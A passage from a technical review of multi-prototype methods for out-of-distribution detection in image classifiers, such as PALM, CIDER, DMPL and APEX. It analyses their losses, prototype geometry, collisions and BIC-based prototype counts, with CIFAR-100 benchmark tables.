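| Rescale each prototype to 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rescale each lamp to 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| After the second round | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| After the third round | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

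Without the equal-share condition, lamp 1 would give 94% of its weight to A and lamp 2 would give 80%, leaving B with little. With the condition, lamp 2 gives two thirds of its weight to B, even though it is closer to A, because lamp 1 is even closer to A. Only relative closeness matters, so if A moved 0.1 closer to both lamps, the factor $u_A$ would shrink to compensate and the result would be the same.

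A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the division sharper: 97% of lamp 1's weight goes to A at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but only 52% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Caron and colleagues found that a high $\varepsilon$ generally led to a useless solution in which every image had the same embedding and belonged equally to all prototypes. They chose $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and found three rounds sufficient. PALM uses the same settings.

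An equal division is harder to justify when a batch contains few images. SwAV handles small batches by adding about 3,000 stored embeddings from earlier batches. PALM's training procedure doesn't store embeddings this way, and it divides each class separately. Lu and colleagues trained the most recent rival methods on batches of 512. A CIFAR-100 batch of that size contains about five images per class, fewer than PALM's six prototypes. The algorithm can still give every prototype an equal total by splitting images into fractions. But if all five images show desk lamps, it will also assign part of them to the prototypes that represent floor lamps. Even in a large batch, equal shares suit a class only if its sub-clusters are about equally common.

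Equal use also does not guarantee that the prototypes differ. If two prototypes are identical, every image is equally similar to both, so the algorithm splits each image's weight evenly between them. Both then receive the same update and remain identical.

The pruning in the third part of the training step is mild. For example, an image with weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03 loses only the 0.03 weight. Pruning stops a prototype from moving toward the images that fit it worst, but it also makes the prototypes' shares slightly unequal again.

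### Moving the prototypes slowly

PALM updates each prototype with a moving average of the images assigned to it, then rescales the result to length one:

$$\mu_{c,k} \leftarrow \alpha\, \mu_{c,k} + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i\,\in\,c} w_{ik}^{c}\, z_i$$

The sum covers the images of class $c$ in the batch. The default $\alpha$ is 0.999, so it takes roughly 700 updates to replace half of a prototype, or about seven passes through CIFAR-100 in batches of 512. With CIDER's setting of 0.5 for the same dataset, a single image replaces half of a prototype.

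Moving prototypes slowly matters more when a class has several of them. An image's assignment to a sub-cluster depends on where the prototypes are, so if they moved quickly, the same image of a lamp could switch sub-clusters from one step to the next. Lu and colleagues found that higher values of $\alpha$ gave better detection, which they attribute to more consistent assignments.

### The two losses

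The first loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(c(i) \mid z_i)$$

Like CIDER's compactness loss, it pulls an example toward its class, but mainly toward the nearest prototype of that class. For the lamp with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, the nearer prototype accounts for 97% of the pull. With equal weights it would still account for 95%, so the weights have little influence on this loss once an example is clearly closer to one prototype. They have more influence on how the prototypes move.

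The denominator of the published formula uses an example's weights for every class, but Lu and colleagues compute them only for the example's own class. If the missing weights were zero, the probability of the correct class would always be 1 and the network would learn nothing, so an implementation must give the other classes nonzero weights.

The second loss, the prototype contrastive loss, compares prototypes with one another. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it most clearly:

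$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}} = -\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} \log \frac{\sum_{k' \neq k} e^{\mu_{c,k} \cdot \mu_{c,k'}/\tau_p}}{\sum_{j \neq c}\sum_{l} e^{\mu_{c,k} \cdot \mu_{j,l}/\tau_p}}$$

The numerator measures a prototype's similarity to the others of its own class, and the denominator its similarity to those of different classes. The loss therefore falls when prototypes of the same class move closer together or those of different classes move apart. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* also includes prototypes of the same class in the denominator, which changes the strength of these effects but not their direction. The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}}$, with $\lambda = 1$ by default.

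The second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together, which works against the reason for having several. It is lowest when all six prototypes of each class coincide and the classes are evenly spaced. The model would then be the same as CIDER's, with six copies of each prototype. The first loss does not prevent this, because it does not push prototypes of the same class apart. The prototypes stay distinct only while the network places different kinds of lamp in different parts of the hypersphere, so that the assignment step has separate groups to divide.

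The second loss probably has only a weak direct effect on the network. It is computed from prototypes alone, so it can change the network only through the embeddings just added to the moving averages. At $\alpha = 0.999$, these embeddings make up about a thousandth of each prototype.

PALM's repulsion between classes is also too diffuse to prevent individual prototypes from colliding. With 100 classes, each prototype has 594 prototypes of other classes in the denominator, and the temperature $\tau_p$ is 0.5. If all of them are at a right angle to the prototype and one then moves to exactly the same place, its term rises from 1 to $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, but the prototype's contribution to the loss rises by only 0.01. In CIDER's dispersion loss, where the temperature is 0.1 and there are 99 other prototypes, the same collision would add 5.4. In their own training run of PALM, Peng and colleagues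 found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes with a cosine similarity above 0.99, for example between leopard and tiger. They attribute the collisions to giving every class the same number of prototypes, but the high temperature is another possible cause.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Lu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 28.02% for PALM and 40.85% for CIDER on the usual five collections. They scored CIDER with kNN and PALM with the Mahalanobis score, so part of the difference comes from the choice of score. They also tested PALM with kNN. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with $k = 300$ for kNN.

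| Training and score | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, kNN | 12.55 | 79.93 | 30.24 | 45.97 | 35.55 | 40.85 |
| PALM, kNN | 6.90 | 61.87 | 14.60 | 30.76 | 37.04 | 30.23 |
| PALM, Mahalanobis | 3.29 | 64.66 | 9.86 | 28.71 | 33.56 | 28.02 |

When both use the same score, PALM is 10.62 points better than CIDER, and switching to the Mahalanobis score adds another 2.21 points. The largest improvement is on Places365, where error rates are highest, while PALM does slightly worse on Textures. The choice of score matters more in the comparison with NPOS, a detector that trains on artificial unfamiliar examples. PALM's lead over NPOS shrinks from 4 points to less than 2 when both use kNN, which gives NPOS an FPR95 of 32.01%.

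The figure of 28.02% comes from a favourable run. Lu and colleagues report an average of 31.34% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points, although the averages they list for the five collections have a mean of 29.08%. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* lists PALM at 33.41%. All these figures are more than 7 points below Lu and colleagues' result for CIDER, which was lower than the 46.89% that Ming and colleagues published. PALM's advantage on this test is therefore larger than the variation between runs, but its exact size is uncertain.

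PALM takes no longer to train than CIDER. On one graphics card, a pass through the training images took 19.9 seconds with PALM, 23.7 with CIDER and 19.2 with the supervised contrastive loss. The 600 prototypes add about 1% to the size of the model.

### Results on other tests

PALM's advantage largely disappears on CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 is 14.96%, compared with 13.01% for CIDER and 9.57% for NPOS, although it has the highest AUROC, at 97.57%. PALM almost eliminates errors on SVHN and LSUN but wrongly accepts 34% of iSUN images, compared with 20% for CIDER. Error rates on CIFAR-10 are already low, which leaves less room for improvement, even though one would expect several prototypes to help with broad classes such as birds and ships.

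The evidence on near-OOD inputs is also mixed. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Lu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 64.40% for PALM and 77.88% for CIDER across four datasets that resemble it. More than half of this difference comes from one dataset of resized ImageNet pictures, where PALM's rate was 27% and CIDER's was 57%. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, PALM did worse than CIDER, at 87% compared with 85%.

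Results on the OpenOOD benchmark show a similar contrast. On its far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, PALM has an AUROC of 92.97%, compared with 80.49% for CIDER. On the near-OOD sets, which contain new classes of familiar-looking objects, PALM reaches 76.89%. This is better than CIDER's 73.10% but below the 80.27% of the baseline, an ordinary softmax classifier.

Lu and colleagues also tested PALM on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with larger images. They started from a trained network and adjusted only its final part for ten passes through the data. PALM had an FPR95 of 33.17%, better than CIDER's 37.47% but slightly worse than SSD+'s 32.35%. SSD+ combines the supervised contrastive loss with the Mahalanobis score and uses no prototypes in training.

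### Which parts of PALM matter

Lu and colleagues varied the number of prototypes within PALM, because PALM and CIDER also differ in their losses and in how quickly the prototypes move. Detection improved as the number rose and was worst with one prototype per class. This supports the idea that several prototypes help, but the single-prototype version must also have dropped or changed the contrastive loss, because with one prototype per class the loss's numerator is an empty sum, whose logarithm is undefined. *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) replaces the separate prototypes of a class with a continuous distribution, which amounts to using infinitely many.

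Soft assignments worked better than hard ones, which assign each image entirely to one prototype. Caron and colleagues found the same in SwAV when they assigned images batch by batch. They think rounding the weights to 0 or 1 is too aggressive and makes training converge quickly but to a worse solution. Hard assignments had worked well for them when they divided the whole dataset at once, so soft weights may help only with small batches, where each division is based on little information.

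Lu and colleagues found that detection improved as pruning kept more of the six weights, up to five. Restricting an image to one or two prototypes therefore hurts detection, and the best setting prunes only one weight.

Removing PALM's prototype contrastive loss raised average FPR95 from 28.02% to 33.77%. FPR95 was 33.04% when the loss had a weight of 0.1 and 27.65% when it had a weight of 0.5. The loss appears to help, but the largest of these differences is only about one and a half times the standard deviation between runs. Even without the loss, PALM's FPR95 is 7 points lower than CIDER's, so most of its advantage comes from something other than this loss.

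The temperature of the first loss has a much larger effect than any of these choices:

| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.05 | 0.1 (default) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 49.70% | 28.02% | 52.88% | 76.82% |
| AUROC | 87.51% | 93.82% | 84.74% | 75.18% |

Halving or doubling the temperature makes PALM worse than CIDER. Using several prototypes per class therefore helps only if the temperature is well chosen, and anyone applying PALM to new data would have to choose it without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

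Lu and colleagues also measured how close familiar images lie to their nearest prototype. The images were closer with PALM than with CIDER, where some had a similarity near zero to their class prototype. The researchers take this as evidence that PALM forms tighter clusters. But part of the difference comes from the number of prototypes, since the nearest of six tends to be closer than a single one even if the embeddings are the same.

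### Sub-clusters without any labels

PALM finds sub-clusters without labels for them, so Lu and colleagues also tried removing the class labels. This version has one pool of prototypes for the whole dataset, and the assignment step divides all the images in a batch among them. The loss for an image with embedding $z$ and weights $w_k$ is

$$\ell(z, w) = -\log \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{e^{z \cdot \mu_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k'} e^{z \cdot \mu_{k'}/\tau}}$$

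The fraction is the probability that the image belongs to prototype $k$, based on similarity alone. The loss is lowest when the prototype with the largest weight has a probability of 1. SwAV instead uses a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the probabilities equal the weights. If an image has weights of two thirds and one third, SwAV's loss would therefore keep it between its two prototypes, while PALM's would pull it toward the one with the larger weight.

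Without labels, the network needs another way to learn which differences between images to ignore. PALM uses swapped prediction, a method from SwAV. The training program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours. It computes the weights from each version and uses them as the target for the other. The network can predict these weights only from what the two versions have in common, so it learns to ignore the crop and colours and to group images by content.

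Trained this way on CIFAR-100, PALM had an average FPR95 of 43.37%. The best competing method without labels, CSI, averaged 53.55%. CSI combines several transformations of each image and needs four times as much computation. PALM had a lower FPR95 than CSI on all five collections, with the largest gap on iSUN (53% against 88%). On Places365, PALM wrongly accepted 86% of the images, about the same as CSI and more than SimCLR, a simpler contrastive method, which accepted 78%.

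Lu and colleagues compared this version with SwAV and with PCL, a similar method that finds its prototypes by periodically clustering the whole training set. PALM's FPR95 was about 29 points lower than PCL's, and SwAV performed much like PCL. SwAV trains its prototypes by gradient descent, while PALM updates them with moving averages. They credit much of the difference to the moving averages, which also helped when they tested them separately.

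The version of PALM trained without labels comes within 3 points of the paper's result for CIDER, which had the labels of all 50,000 training images. Grouping similar images without knowing their classes can thus provide much of what a distance-based detector needs. Using class labels still lowered PALM's FPR95 by 15 points.

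## Gaps between the sub-clusters of a class

PALM finds several sub-clusters in a class, but its second loss pulls their prototypes toward one another. The opposite approach keeps the prototypes apart, leaving gaps inside the class so that unfamiliar inputs that land there can be detected. *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection via diversified multi-prototype contrastive learning* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such detector, DMPL. According to *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, DMPL combines coarse and fine prototypes and mainly aims to create gaps between the fine sub-clusters. That one-sentence description does not cover DMPL's losses, how it builds the two levels, or how it scores an input, but the geometry of the idea can be worked out without them.

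### A class on a circle

If embeddings lie on a circle, one angle describes each of them. In the lamp example, desk lamps spread 10° to either side of 0° and floor lamps 10° to either side of 80°. With equal numbers of both, the class-level prototype points to 40°. The farthest lamps, at −10° and 90°, are 50° away from it, so to accept every lamp, a detector must allow cosine similarities as low as cos 50° = 0.643. An unfamiliar object at 40°, such as a microphone stand that slightly resembles both kinds of lamp, has a similarity of 1, which is higher than that of any lamp.

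With two sub-class prototypes, at 0° and 80°, every lamp is within 10° of a prototype, so the threshold can rise to cos 10° = 0.985. The object at 40° has a similarity of cos 40° = 0.766 to each prototype, so the detector rejects it.

The result depends on how far apart the sub-clusters are. Let $s$ be the angle between the two prototypes and $r$ the radius of each sub-cluster. The first sub-cluster ends at $r$ and the second begins at $s - r$, which leaves an empty arc of

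$$(s - r) - r = s - 2r$$

A gap therefore exists only if the separation is more than twice the radius, $s > 2r$. The midpoint between the prototypes gives the same condition, since it is $s/2$ from each and the detector rejects it if $s/2 > r$. If the sub-clusters have different radii, the separation must exceed their sum. The table shows the effect of increasing the separation at a radius of 10°.

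| Angle between sub-class prototypes | Arc accepted with one class-level prototype | Arc accepted with two sub-class prototypes | Gap | Similarity of the midpoint to either sub-class prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20° | 20° | none | 1.000 |
| 20° | 40° | 40° | none | 0.985 |
| 40° | 60° | 40° | 20° | 0.940 |
| 80° | 100° | 40° | 60° | 0.766 |

At 20° the sub-clusters touch. The midpoint's similarity equals the threshold, and two prototypes accept exactly the same arc as one.

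The condition also has a form that needs only the threshold $t$ and the similarity of the two prototypes. Since $t = \cos r$ and $\cos 2r = 2\cos^2 r - 1$, the detector rejects the midpoint if

$$\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2 < 2t^2 - 1$$

With $t = 0.985$, the prototypes need a similarity below 0.94, which is easy to achieve. With the threshold of 0.62 that rejected the bicycle, they would need a similarity below −0.23, or an angle of more than 103°. A gap therefore requires sub-clusters that are both tight and separate. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle of 21° between an image and its class prototype. Sub-clusters with a radius of 21° would have to be more than 42° apart, and in practice even farther, because many images lie farther from the prototype than average.

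Sub-class prototypes have a second advantage on an ordinary sphere, even without a gap between sub-clusters. A circular region wide enough to cover two sub-clusters side by side extends just as far at right angles to the line between them, where there are no lamps. Two touching sub-clusters, each with a radius of 10°, cover about half the area of the 20°-radius region that contains both. Better detection with several prototypes is therefore not evidence of gaps. PALM can benefit from the closer fit even though it draws the prototypes of a class together.

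### What the class-level prototype adds

Training that only pushed sub-clusters apart could mix a class's sub-clusters with those of other classes. For example, if desk lamps are at 0°, floor lamps at 80° and clocks at 110°, floor lamps are closer to clocks (30°) than to desk lamps (80°). A classifier that picks the nearest class-level prototype would label a typical floor lamp a clock, because it is 30° from the clock prototype and 40° from the lamp prototype, which is at 40°. A class-level loss can prevent this by pulling both kinds of lamp toward their shared prototype and away from those of other classes.

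The two levels together limit how far apart the sub-clusters can be. The outermost lamps are $s/2 + r$ from the class-level prototype. If the nearest prototype of another class is at an angle $D$ from it, these lamps are sure to be closer to their own only if $D$ is more than twice that distance, or $s + 2r$. Together with the gap condition, this gives

$$2r < s < D - 2r$$

For a radius of 10° and classes 90° apart, the separation between sub-clusters can be anywhere from 20° to 70°. For the 21° and 87.5° that Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the range narrows to 42° to 45.5°. In 128 dimensions, unlike on a circle, a class can spread in directions that do not lead toward any other class, so the upper limit applies only to a sub-cluster that lies toward another class.

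Training also has to find a separation in this range, with one loss pulling the sub-clusters together and another pushing them apart. A simplified loss shows how sensitive the balance can be. It rewards the similarity of the sub-class prototypes to a class-level prototype midway between them, and it penalises their similarity to each other with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L(s) = -\cos\frac{s}{2} + \lambda \cos s$$

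Its derivative is

$$L'(s) = \sin\frac{s}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} - 2\lambda\cos\frac{s}{2}\right)$$

If $\lambda$ is at most 1/4, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the loss is lowest at $s = 0$ and the sub-clusters merge. Above 1/4, the loss is lowest where $\cos(s/2) = 1/(4\lambda)$, which puts the prototypes 67° apart at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 120° apart at $\lambda = 0.5$. For sub-clusters with a radius of 10°, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.3 therefore opens a gap of 47° where there was none. These numbers do not carry over to DMPL, because practical losses contain exponentials and many other classes. But any method that both gathers a class and spreads its sub-clusters has to balance the two without seeing the unfamiliar inputs.

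### How to keep the prototypes of a class apart

Methods built for other purposes offer several ways to do the spreading. *ProtoVAE* (2022) describes an image classifier that explains its decisions by means of prototypes, which are useful as explanations only if they differ. It adds a loss term that favours prototypes of the same class being orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and stand at right angles to one another. For $K$ prototypes of length one, placed as the columns of a matrix $P$, a term of this kind is

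$$\lVert P^{\top}P - I \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k \neq l} (\mu_k \cdot \mu_l)^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between the table of all pairwise similarities and the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two prototypes, the penalty is 1.77 when they are 20° apart, 0.06 at 80° and 0 at 90°.

A right angle between sub-clusters is a large separation for a detector that also has a class level. The mean direction of six mutually orthogonal prototypes has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ to each of them, an angle of 66°. If the prototypes of different classes are also roughly at right angles, floor lamps are about as far from desk lamps as from trucks, and the distances no longer show which sub-clusters belong to the same class. *ProtoVAE* handles this with a separate linear classifier that learns to distinguish the classes. A detector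 that relies on class-level distance would do better with a smaller separation, just large enough to satisfy $s > 2r$.

Prototypes can go unused or duplicate one another. *Diversified Multi-prototype Representation for Semi-supervised Segmentation*, by Peng, Desrosiers and Pedersoli, addresses each problem with a separate loss. Its system labels the regions of medical images, using several prototypes for each kind of region. One loss, based on mutual information, makes the network use all the prototypes. The other discourages duplicates by pushing the prototypes toward right angles to one another. PALM addresses only the problem of unused prototypes.

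Moving prototypes apart does not by itself open a gap in the data. If the embeddings do not move as well, familiar inputs end up far from every prototype. In methods that compute prototypes as slow moving averages, a loss on the prototypes also has little effect on the network. *Subclass-Aware Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning for Inflammatory Bowel Disease Classification from Colonoscopy Images* avoids both problems by applying its loss to the images, which moves their embeddings directly. It assigns each image that the network classifies confidently to one of several prototypes of its class. A contrastive loss then pulls together the images in a sub-cluster and keeps them distinct from those in other sub-clusters. The method was meant to improve diagnosis, however, and a better classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

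*A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) describes another option, a method that searches each class for diverse, high-quality prototypes before optimising the feature space. Open-set recognition is closely related to OOD detection and requires a system to classify inputs from known classes and reject those from unknown ones. Choosing the prototypes first reduces the risk that they merge during training, but the choice then depends on a feature space that has not yet been trained to separate the sub-clusters.

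### The case for drawing them together

Several later detectors, including the one by Peng and colleagues, keep PALM's contrastive loss. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* treats this loss as a prior, a built-in preference for classes that are compact and far from one another.

The method in that paper, PID, goes further and removes prototypes that lie far from the others of their class. It divides a prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class by its distance to the nearest one of its own class, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If the ratio is below 2.5, PID marks the prototype for removal. The two lamp prototypes at 0° and 80° are $1 - \cos 80° = 0.83$ apart. No two vectors can be more than 2 apart, so each has a ratio of at most 2.4, and PID would mark both for removal wherever the other classes lie. If the nearest other class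 is at a right angle, PID keeps a prototype only if another from its own class is within 53°. PID can therefore keep moderate gaps, such as one between narrow sub-clusters 40° apart, but not wide ones.

The circle example provides a good argument for gathering the sub-clusters together. With sub-class prototypes, the accepted arc is 40° at every separation from 20° upward, so spreading the sub-clusters further does not shrink the region in which the detector makes mistakes. It only moves empty space from outside the class to inside it. Bringing the sub-clusters closer than 20° shrinks the region, down to 20° when they coincide. If unfamiliar inputs were scattered evenly around the circle, the best arrangement would be no separation, provided the network could map both kinds of lamp to the same place.

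Spreading can be the better choice if the network cannot merge the two kinds of lamp, because gathering would then pull the prototypes together while the lamp embeddings stayed apart. It can also be better if unfamiliar inputs land between the sub-clusters more often than elsewhere, as the microphone stand does. This resembles CIDER's assumption that a fox lands between cats and dogs, except that here the input falls between two parts of the same class. To land there, the microphone stand would have to resemble desk lamps and floor lamps about equally, because anything that resembles floor lamps much more would land near them.

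Whether a gap is useful also depends on the score. The Mahalanobis score, which PALM and PID both use, gives the object at 40° the best possible value, however empty its surroundings are, because the object lies at the class mean. This score works better when the sub-clusters are gathered, because spreading them would mean accepting lamps farther from the class mean. The kNN score detects the gap without using prototypes, because the object at 40° is 30° from the nearest real lamp. A method that spreads sub-clusters therefore needs a score that responds to the space between them. Peng and colleagues rate each prototype partly by its separation from prototypes of other classes, so a gap within a class does not affect that rating.

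The available measurements do not show which approach is better. Lu and colleagues found that PALM did worse without its contrastive loss, which seems to favour gathering, but the same loss also pushes different classes apart, and either effect could explain the change. On CIFAR-100, *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* reports an FPR95 of 35.9% for DMPL and 33.4% for PALM, but this difference is small, and the methods may also differ in ways other than how they space their prototypes. A direct test would keep the class-level prototypes in place, vary only the angle between the sub-class prototypes, and use a score that can detect gaps. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test at the class level, in which they fixed the angle between classes and changed nothing else.

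### Where unfamiliar inputs land

*A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* reports that in earlier open-set recognition methods, known and unknown classes tended to occupy the same central part of the feature space. It describes one remedy that confines the prototypes of known classes to the edge. *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) also constrains where the prototypes lie, because tighter clusters alone left some open-space risk, meaning that inputs from regions without training examples could still be accepted.

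These central inputs fall in a gap within a class only if that class has sub-clusters on different sides of the centre. The class mean then lies near the centre, among the unknown inputs, so a single prototype would be a particularly bad choice. If each class instead occupies its own stretch of the edge, the central inputs lie outside every class, and gaps between classes matter more than gaps within them. Embeddings scaled to length one lie on the surface of a hypersphere and cannot occupy its centre, so this evidence applies to them only indirectly.

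*Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition* (2021) argues against using several prototypes per class because they can leave a cluster too loose and so increase open-space risk. This is a danger for a class without natural sub-clusters, such as oranges. If a spreading loss pushes two prototypes for oranges 20° apart and the embeddings follow, the cluster widens from an arc of 20° to one of 40° without opening a gap. The objection is weaker for lamps if a single prototype would have to cover both kinds and the space between them.

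Labels can remove the doubt about whether the clusters are real. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) applies the same geometry to classes instead of sub-clusters. It treats all of CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, compresses each labelled class into its own region of the hypersphere, and detects unfamiliar inputs by their distance from these "islands". The islands correspond to categories that people have already distinguished. Sub-clusters within a class usually have no such labels, and an algorithm set to find six will return six whether or not the class has that many kinds.

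Wide gaps between real sub-clusters don't help the detector reject an unfamiliar input that lands inside a sub-cluster. An object at 5° on the circle has a similarity of 0.996 to the desk-lamp prototype, so the detector accepts it whether the floor lamps are at 20°, at 80° or on the opposite side. Near-OOD inputs are the most likely to land inside a sub-cluster.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a test of out-of-distribution detection with ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. The network was trained on photographs of 150 of 200 bird species, and the detector scored each image by its distance to the nearest prototype. AUROC was 95.8% for photographs of house numbers but only 69.1% for the 50 species left out of training, because many of these birds were as close to a known prototype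 as the familiar ones. The prototypes represent parts of birds rather than sub-clusters of a class, and the paper cautions that the test may not fully represent how known and unknown prototypes are separated. But an unfamiliar species with familiar features would cause the same difficulty for sub-class prototypes, even if there were more space between them.

The opposite error occurs when real members of a class lie in the gap. An adjustable lamp that can stand on a desk or on the floor might have an embedding at 40°. The class-level prototype accepts it easily, but the sub-class prototypes reject it at a cosine similarity of 0.766, just as they reject the microphone stand. If such lamps are rare, the detector wrongly rejects only a few images.

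If the adjustable lamps make up more than 5% of the familiar inputs, a threshold that accepts 95% of those inputs has to fall to 0.766 to include some of the lamps. The detector then accepts everything within 40° of either prototype, an arc from −40° to 120°. This 160° arc is wider than the 100° arc for the single class-level prototype, so the sub-class model is the worse detector here. A third prototype at 40° would allow the threshold to return to 0.985 and reduce the accepted range to 60° in total, as long as the adjustable lamps also stay within 10° of their prototype.

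## How many prototypes each class should have

A third prototype helps a class that contains desk, floor and adjustable lamps, but it does not help a class of oranges. The number of prototypes can range from one per class, which gives CIDER's model, to one per training image, which makes the distance to the nearest prototype a kNN score with $k = 1$. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so PALM's default of six prototypes per class leaves about 83 images for each prototype.

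Using more prototypes captures the shape of a class more closely but leaves fewer images for each prototype. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so for the same scatter, a prototype based on a sixth of the class is about 2.4 times as uncertain as the class mean. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses a single averaged prototype per class partly for this reason. It has only 16 images per class, and using more than four barely improved its results. According to the paper, several prototypes should help when a class has distinct visual sub-groups, but it leaves choosing the number for each class to future work.

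Lu and colleagues describe PALM's fixed number of prototypes per class as a limitation. PALM worked with various numbers of prototypes on CIFAR-100, but they expect problems on datasets whose classes need different numbers. They suggest non-parametric Bayesian methods, which infer the number of clusters from the data.

### Prototype collision

A prototype collision occurs when two prototypes of different classes lie at almost the same place. Peng and colleagues measure how close a prototype comes to this with a separation score, which is 1 minus its cosine similarity to the nearest prototype of another class:

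$$Q_S(\mu_{c,k}) = 1 - \max_{j \neq c,\; l} \; \mu_{c,k} \cdot \mu_{j,l}$$

They count a score below 0.01, or an angle of less than about 8°, as a collision. They describe the 55 collisions in their run of PALM as pairs, but 55 is probably the number of individual prototypes, because they give the share of prototypes involved as 9.17%, which is 55 out of 600. Besides leopards and tigers, the collisions involved roses and tulips, which have similar colours and shapes, and buses and trains, which have similar outlines and backgrounds.

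A fixed number of prototypes could cause this because PALM's assignment step gives each prototype of a class an equal share of that class's images. If leopards form only three natural groups, PALM still divides them among six prototypes, and one may be assigned the leopards that look most like tigers. A tiger prototype may likewise be assigned the tigers that look most like leopards, and the two prototypes can then end up close together. A single average over all leopards would be farther from the tigers.

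If the prototypes for leopard and tiger coincide, every input is equally far from both, so a classifier cannot use distance to separate the two classes. The harm to OOD detection is less obvious. Two coinciding prototypes cover the same region as one, so the overlap does not by itself make the detector accept more unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing the numbers before training

Peng and colleagues' detector, APEX, gives each class its own number of prototypes. Before training, it passes the training images through DINOv2, an image network that has already learned general visual features from a large collection of other images. For each class, it fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components $k$ to these features. It then chooses the number with the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

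$$K_c = \arg\min_{k} \; \Big[ N(k, D)\, \ln n_c \;-\; 2 \ln \hat{L}_c(k) \Big]$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, $D$ is the number of feature dimensions, $\hat{L}_c(k)$ is the highest likelihood that a mixture of $k$ Gaussians reaches on those images, and $N(k, D)$ is the number of free parameters in the mixture. Extra components improve the fit, which lowers the second term, but they also add parameters, which raises the first. Another component therefore lowers the BIC only if the second term falls by more than the first rises.

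Suppose each of the 500 images in a class has a single feature. Each Gaussian then needs a mean and a variance, and the relative sizes of the components add $k - 1$ parameters. With invented log-likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

| Components | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −900 | 12.4 | 1812.4 |
| 2 | 5 | −850 | 31.1 | 1731.1 |
| 3 | 8 | −845 | 49.7 | 1739.7 |

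The third component improves the fit slightly, but not enough to pay for its three parameters, so the class gets two prototypes.

With hundreds of features, the result depends heavily on whether the Gaussians have full or diagonal covariance matrices. A full matrix has $D(D+1)/2$ parameters, while a diagonal one, which ignores correlations between features, has only $D$. *Study of Class-Incremental Radio Frequency Fingerprint Recognition Without Storing Exemplars* (2026), which fits such mixtures to features of radio signals, uses diagonal matrices because full ones overfit when examples are few. With the 768 features that a common version of DINOv2 produces, another component adds 296,065 parameters with a full matrix and 1,537 with a diagonal one. For a class of 500 images, the log-likelihood must therefore rise by about 1,840 per image in the full case, but by only 9.6 in the diagonal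 case. Narrowing the spread by slightly more than 1% in every direction would produce the rise needed in the diagonal case. 500 images are also too few to determine a full 768-by-768 covariance matrix.

*Uncertainty-Aware PCA for Arbitrarily Distributed Data Modeled by Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) also reports that BIC was unstable in the original high-dimensional space, where the penalty term dominated the score. The paper therefore chooses the number of components after reducing the data with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

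Features from a large pre-trained network may also have little sub-cluster structure. *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces* (2024) classified features from two such networks, CLIP and ImageBind, and found no major advantage in using more than one Gaussian per class. The paper suggests that the networks' contrastive training may be the reason. This is only indirect evidence about APEX, because the paper studied classification and used other networks.

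APEX takes only the number of prototypes from the mixtures. It then learns the prototypes in the embedding of a new network, using a model and losses similar to PALM's. If DINOv2 separates lamps into four groups by shape, the new network, trained only on CIFAR-100, may not form the same four.

### Shuffling the numbers among the classes

Using the Mahalanobis score, Peng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 30.10% when BIC sets the number of prototypes for each class, and 33.41% when every class has six. None of the several other fixed numbers they tried did as well as BIC. To test whether it matters which classes get more prototypes, they shuffled the BIC numbers randomly among the classes. They also generated the numbers randomly in two ways.

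| Numbers of prototypes | Collisions | Lowest separation score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class | 55 | 0.000 | 33.41% | 92.47% |
| Random, uniform | 25 | 0.005 | 32.74% | 91.79% |
| Random, Dirichlet | 22 | 0.007 | 31.89% | 92.04% |
| BIC, shuffled among classes | 18 | 0.008 | 30.81% | 92.41% |
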